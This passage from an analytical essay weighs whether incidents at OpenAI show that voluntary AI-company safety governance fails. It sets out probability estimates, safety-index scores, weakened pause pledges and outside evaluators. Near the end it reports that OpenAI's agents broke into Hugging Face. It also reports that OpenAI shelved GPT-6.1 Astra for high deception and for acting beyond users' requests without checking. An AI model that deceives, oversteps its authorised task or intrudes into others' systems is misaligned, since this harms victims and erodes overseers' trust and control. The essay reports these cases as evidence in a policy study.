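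Many of the incidents in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so if she misread Altman, all of those incidents become doubtful. The four directors' agreement is also weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be because, according to Toner, they had talked everything over "very intensively" for weeks before deciding.

The strength of this evidence also depends on how people collected it. Sutskever already thought the board should dismiss Altman when he included the screenshots, which he testified he did to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". A chief executive has thousands of conversations a year, and a determined colleague could probably find ten contradictions in an honest chief executive's messages. To know whether ten is a lot, we would need a similar search of other chief executives' messages, and nobody has done one.

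For the board's purposes, general carelessness is not much of an excuse, because directors who get wrong information from a careless chief executive are as badly informed as directors he has lied to. The pattern of wrong information is therefore better evidence that the board could not oversee OpenAI through Altman than that he set out to deceive the directors.

The pattern is weaker evidence that commercial pressure defeats safeguards. "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," Amodei wrote, and Toner argued that Altman had behaved in the same way in earlier jobs. If they are right, his character could have caused much of the trouble without pressure from investors. A critic can still conclude that OpenAI's structure failed to restrain a difficult chief executive, which is also a failure of voluntary governance.

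The purely personal explanation is also incomplete, because Altman was not the only one making decisions. Murati, who had serious complaints about Altman herself, helped refuse the Superalignment team's requests for chips. Kwon and Lightcap signed exit documents. According to Fortune, Murati often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and a more aggressive commercial team. Such arguments would probably have arisen under a more candid chief executive too.

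### What each event adds

The best way to avoid double counting is to take the events one at a time and ask how much each would change our minds if we already knew about the others. The order affects how much credit each event gets, but not the total. Starting with the board crisis, which showed that the directors could not make their most important decision last, the others add roughly the following:

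- The compute shortage adds a moderate amount. It would add little if it was only a result of Sutskever's defeat, but Murati's reported remark and Kahn's sixth source suggest that OpenAI was not going to deliver the compute anyway.
- The resignations add little beyond the shortage and the crisis. Kokotajlo's adds the most, because his doubts were older than the crisis and went beyond one team's budget.
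- The closing of the Superalignment team adds less still. It is not worthless, because OpenAI could have appointed new leaders for the roughly 25 people who remained.
- The India test adds evidence that safety procedures were already failing in 2022, although Microsoft ran the test and the directors' distrust of Altman already includes his silence about it.
- The exit agreements are the most independent item, since they predate the crisis by four years and we know them from signed documents. But they were not a safeguard that gave way under pressure. They support the claim that outsiders could not find out what was happening, and say little about why OpenAI's safeguards failed.
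- The hurried testing of GPT-4o involved a different team and mostly different witnesses, and it is the clearest case of a launch date putting pressure on safety work. Its weakness is that the testers seem to have completed every test.

An event outside the chain can be stronger evidence than several events inside it. In the numerical example, the shortage, the resignations and the closing together multiply the odds by about 1.7. The hurried testing of GPT-4o alone multiplies them by 2 if the board crisis did not cause it and such testing is twice as likely at a company whose safeguards yield to commercial pressure as at one whose safeguards hold. Warren and Trahan included the episode in their letter, but Salib could not have known of it in May 2024, and Saunders and Kokotajlo left it off their list in August.

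## Can one company's record show that voluntary governance fails?

Even if critics consider each event at OpenAI separately, all their evidence comes from one company. That evidence may be enough to judge OpenAI, but it gives only limited support to Toner, McCauley and Saunders's argument that governments should regulate the whole industry.

### The ceiling on evidence from one company

Suppose voluntary safeguards eventually fail at 80% of AI companies on a pessimistic view and at 30% on an optimistic one. If we know for certain that they failed at OpenAI, that failure is about 2.7 times (80/30) as likely on the pessimistic view. Someone who previously thought the two views equally likely should now give the pessimistic one a probability of about 73%.

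Further incidents at OpenAI cannot push the ratio above 2.7. They only make us more confident that its safeguards failed, and we can't be more than certain. If the incidents are k times as likely at a company whose safeguards failed as at one whose safeguards held, the ratio is:

(0.8 × k + 0.2) / (0.3 × k + 0.7)

In the earlier example, four events at OpenAI had a combined likelihood ratio of about 5 if they were linked and 81 if they were independent. Using those numbers for k gives likelihood ratios of 1.9 and 2.6, which raise a starting probability of 50% to 66% or 72%. Double counting therefore has little effect on our judgment of the industry, although it greatly affects our judgment of OpenAI.

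A critic who wants to regulate the industry would learn more from one well-documented failure at Google than from a tenth incident at OpenAI. If a second company's safeguards also failed, for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's, the ratio would rise to 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7. A third such failure would raise it to about 19.

The ceiling also depends on how typical OpenAI was. Toner and McCauley thought it was more likely than other companies to succeed at voluntary governance, while Dario Amodei blamed Altman personally, which would make OpenAI more likely than others to fail. The table gives invented figures for both possibilities.

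| OpenAI was | Chance it fails on the pessimistic view | Chance it fails on the optimistic view | Ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a typical company | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% |
| unusually likely to succeed | 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% |
| unusually likely to fail | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% |

OpenAI's failure is as much evidence against voluntary governance as the failures of two ordinary companies would be if Toner and McCauley are right, but very little evidence if Amodei is right.

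### Was OpenAI the likeliest company to succeed?

Social scientists who can study only one case sometimes choose a "most likely case", one where a theory should do well. If the theory fails even there, it will probably fail everywhere. The political scientist Levy, in *Case Studies*, calls this the "inverse Sinatra inference", after the singer's line about New York.

His example is Graham Allison's 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis. The theory that governments act like a single rational person should hold in a crisis if it holds anywhere. But Allison found that many of its predictions were wrong, and that theories about bureaucratic routine and internal politics fitted better. The same findings would not have been surprising in a study of an ordinary budget.

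Toner and McCauley reason in the same way about the theory that an AI company can govern itself. But Levy accepts this reasoning only if the theory makes fairly precise predictions and the researcher decides in advance what evidence would count against it. The theory of self-governance is not precise. For example, it is unclear under this theory whether a company has failed if its board loses a fight over the chief executive but its staff still test every model.

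The two directors also made their claim after OpenAI's board had lost. In the same article, Toner and McCauley call the structure "unprecedented" and write that "it seemed worth trying". People usually describe experiments that way, and an unprecedented experiment has no track record to suggest that it is likely to succeed.

Even academics often make this kind of judgment loosely. Hertog describes the grounds for choosing such cases in the older literature as "relatively hazy". Rohlfing reports a newer objection from the methodologists Beach and Pedersen, who argue that most-likely cases make no sense for researchers who want to trace how a cause produced its effect. Most of the debate about OpenAI is an attempt to trace causes in this way.

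As Levy points out, a case that suggested a theory cannot also test it. Toner and McCauley came to distrust self-governance because of what they saw at OpenAI, so testing their view requires evidence from other companies.

Their claim is still reasonable for one safeguard, OpenAI's board. Few boards have had so much formal power over a company and so little duty to its investors, so if this one was defeated within a week, weaker boards are unlikely to do better. The claim is much less convincing for the Superalignment team, which had no protected budget, no say over releases, and nothing else that made it more likely to survive than a safety team at any other company.

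### How much can Altman's character explain?

Levy adds that a most-likely case is most useful when the rival explanation was unlikely to apply there. At OpenAI, the rival explanation is Altman himself. In a *New Yorker* passage that Zvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz write that most of the people they interviewed agreed with Amodei and Sutskever that Altman has a "relentless will to power" unusual even among powerful industrialists. If that is right, OpenAI's safeguards faced a harder test than most companies' would, and their failure is weaker evidence that other companies' safeguards would fail.

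However, some of the disputed decisions and bad ideas came from other executives. The same article describes a "countries plan" from OpenAI's early years, in which executives discussed making governments compete to fund the company. According to Jack Clark, then its policy director, Brockman wanted a "prisoner's dilemma" in which refusing to pay would feel dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious, but Zvi thinks the reporting shows he was.

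Attributing OpenAI's conduct to Altman personally is also a weaker defense of voluntary governance than it seems. The AI critic Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, asks whether readers would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Marcus wouldn't, so he wants outside review. His argument requires only that some AI companies will have untrustworthy chief executives whom outsiders cannot remove, not that commercial pressure defeats safeguards at every company.

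Anthropic is a natural test of Amodei's diagnosis because he runs it. If Altman was the main problem at OpenAI, a company with a different leader and structure should have kept its promises noticeably better than OpenAI did.

### Scores on the White House commitments

The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues is the broadest comparison of AI companies' promises with their conduct. They divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group decided the rest.

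OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

OpenAI's first place seems to support Toner and McCauley, but the scores measure how well companies document their safety work more than how safely they behave. The researchers counted only companies' own publications, which excluded the leaks and press reports that supplied most of the evidence about OpenAI's troubles. They also gave credit for a good step even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a commitment, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments.

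One indicator, on empowering trust and safety teams, is closely related to the disputes of 2024. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI's result was typical. It failed, as did 13 of the other 15 companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft. Only Google and Inflection passed.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because they list Palantir among the companies with no points but also show it with full marks. Both figures are low for a commitment that matters to national security, although a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences in public.

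### Weakened pledges at Anthropic, Google and xAI

In the more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute in July, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. No company got better than a C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI failed, with xAI falling from fourth place to seventh.

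The institute works to reduce existential risks, and several of its reviewers are well-known advocates of stronger AI safety measures, so a different panel might have graded more generously. Its factual findings about changed policies matter more than the letter grades. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, which meant stopping work on a model that approached a stated danger threshold, whatever their rivals did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

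The details differ from company to company:

- Anthropic retreated from its pause commitments in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. The reviewers want it to reverse the change.
- Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and misaligned models, but it too went back on pause commitments. The reviewers could not tell which body inside the company, if any, can halt a release against the wishes of its executives.
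- xAI has danger thresholds, but no procedure connects crossing one with a decision about release. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.
- OpenAI had loosened its rules by April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported a new line in its Preparedness Framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Other parts of OpenAI's history also have parallels at other companies. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

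Anthropic's retreat is the most informative case because Altman had no role in running the company. It counts against the idea that OpenAI's troubles were all due to him. Anthropic still earned the highest grade and led in five of the six areas, so leadership and structure may well make some difference. But they did not prevent the company from giving up the pledge that would have been hardest to keep.

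A company that openly changes its policy has not broken it, and there is a respectable argument for the change. If a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the leading models will come from less careful companies. Stuart Russell, a member of the institute's panel, is not persuaded. He says companies used to promise to release systems only with suitable safety measures and now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

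The four retreats are also connected. Some of the companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do, so one company's retreat makes the next more likely, even on the optimistic view. Suppose that once OpenAI's safeguards have failed, a second company's failure is 90% likely on the pessimistic view and 60% likely on the optimistic one. The second failure is then only 1.5 times as likely on the pessimistic view, and the two failures together are 4 times as likely, compared with about 7 times if they were independent.

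The same dependence gives critics a different argument, about the system rather than the average company. Imagine four companies, each with an 80% chance of keeping its pledge if left to itself. The chance that all four keep it is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If one company's retreat leads the others to drop their pledges too, the arrangement is more likely to collapse than to hold, even though each company on its own is fairly reliable. A binding rule that covered every company would remove the excuse that a competitor had retreated first.

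### OpenAI's slowdown and GPT-6.1 Astra

Defenders of voluntary governance had some good evidence of their own by the autumn of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

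OpenAI also extended its monitoring of what models do during training and testing, and estimated that this increased the compute needed for the monitored activity by about 20%. This figure is not comparable with the 2023 pledge, which covered a fifth of all the compute the company had secured. Still, OpenAI devoted real resources to monitoring without a law that specified the amount.

Then, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the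 model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported what it had done.

The decision shows that a company's own safeguards can stop a launch. With GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began. The two cases are not fully comparable, because nobody has reported that GPT-4o failed a test. OpenAI did not have to choose in 2024 between acting on a bad result and keeping a launch date.

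One success, like one failure, can provide only limited evidence. In the figures above, safeguards hold at 20% of companies on the pessimistic view and 70% on the optimistic one, so a success at OpenAI favours the optimistic view by 3.5 to 1. But those figures apply to ordinary conditions. If public pressure would have made almost any company hold back such a model, the chances of success might be 80% and 90%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1 to 1.

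### How voluntary was the restraint?

OpenAI was under considerable pressure. TechSpot noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened AI companies with Senate action if they did not slow down, and that OpenAI announced its slowdown little more than a week later. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) that by the time OpenAI shelved Astra, there was a broader push within the industry to delay more autonomous systems until safety work caught up.

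Some of OpenAI's promises were also no longer purely voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices matched SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is unclear whether the promises it was legally required to keep included the tests that Astra failed. The Future of Life Institute also observed that five companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that the deadlines helped.

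None of this proves that OpenAI acted only because of pressure. In August the company cited the break-in and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. A company that responds to a real danger is doing what voluntary governance is supposed to do. But the danger, the publicity and the law all arrived within a few months, so the events of 2026 don't show which mattered most. A costly delay in a year without such outside pressure would be better evidence that voluntary governance works. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in September that the company would slow or stop unsafe systems "as we have done before", but he gave no earlier examples.

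Lehane no longer defends voluntary governance as sufficient. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he writes that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asks Congress for mandatory national rules. He also endorses four California bills, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to support. In 2024, OpenAI cited voluntary commitments as one reason to reject SB 1047.

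This concession is striking but not neutral, because a company that expects regulation has an interest in shaping it, and national rules would also bind OpenAI's rivals. Still, the position is not simply self-serving, since Lehane wants the strictest duties to fall on a handful of leading developers, including OpenAI. In the meantime, he proposes that the leading companies agree on their own voluntary standards.

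### Evaluators inside the companies

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, an outside evaluator, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

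OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A month earlier, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, one of whom said he was fired over his contacts with METR.

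These arrangements address a problem seen throughout the events of 2024, when outsiders depended on leaks and resignations to learn what was happening. They also improve on METR's own earlier work. In the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Participants could also redact non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

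METR's first results from inside Anthropic show both the value and the limits of that access. In November the evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Few companies would pay for a consultant's report that publicly contradicted them. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take the central estimate largely on trust.

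METR's staff also have less independence and power than the bank examiners they are compared to. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot remove them. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and cannot stop a release. Their presence makes it harder for a company to break a promise unnoticed, but the company still decides what to do about their findings.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

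On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claim.

The suit came seven weeks after OpenAI shelved Astra, so it did not cause that decision, although the company's lawyers could presumably see that legal trouble was possible. If California wins, AI companies will have a financial reason to keep safeguards even where no statute requires them.

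But a lawsuit of this kind usually requires an injury. Hugging Face was a victim a court could identify. The researchers who never got their computing power in 2023 had a grievance against OpenAI, but the shortage had not yet hurt anyone outside the company.
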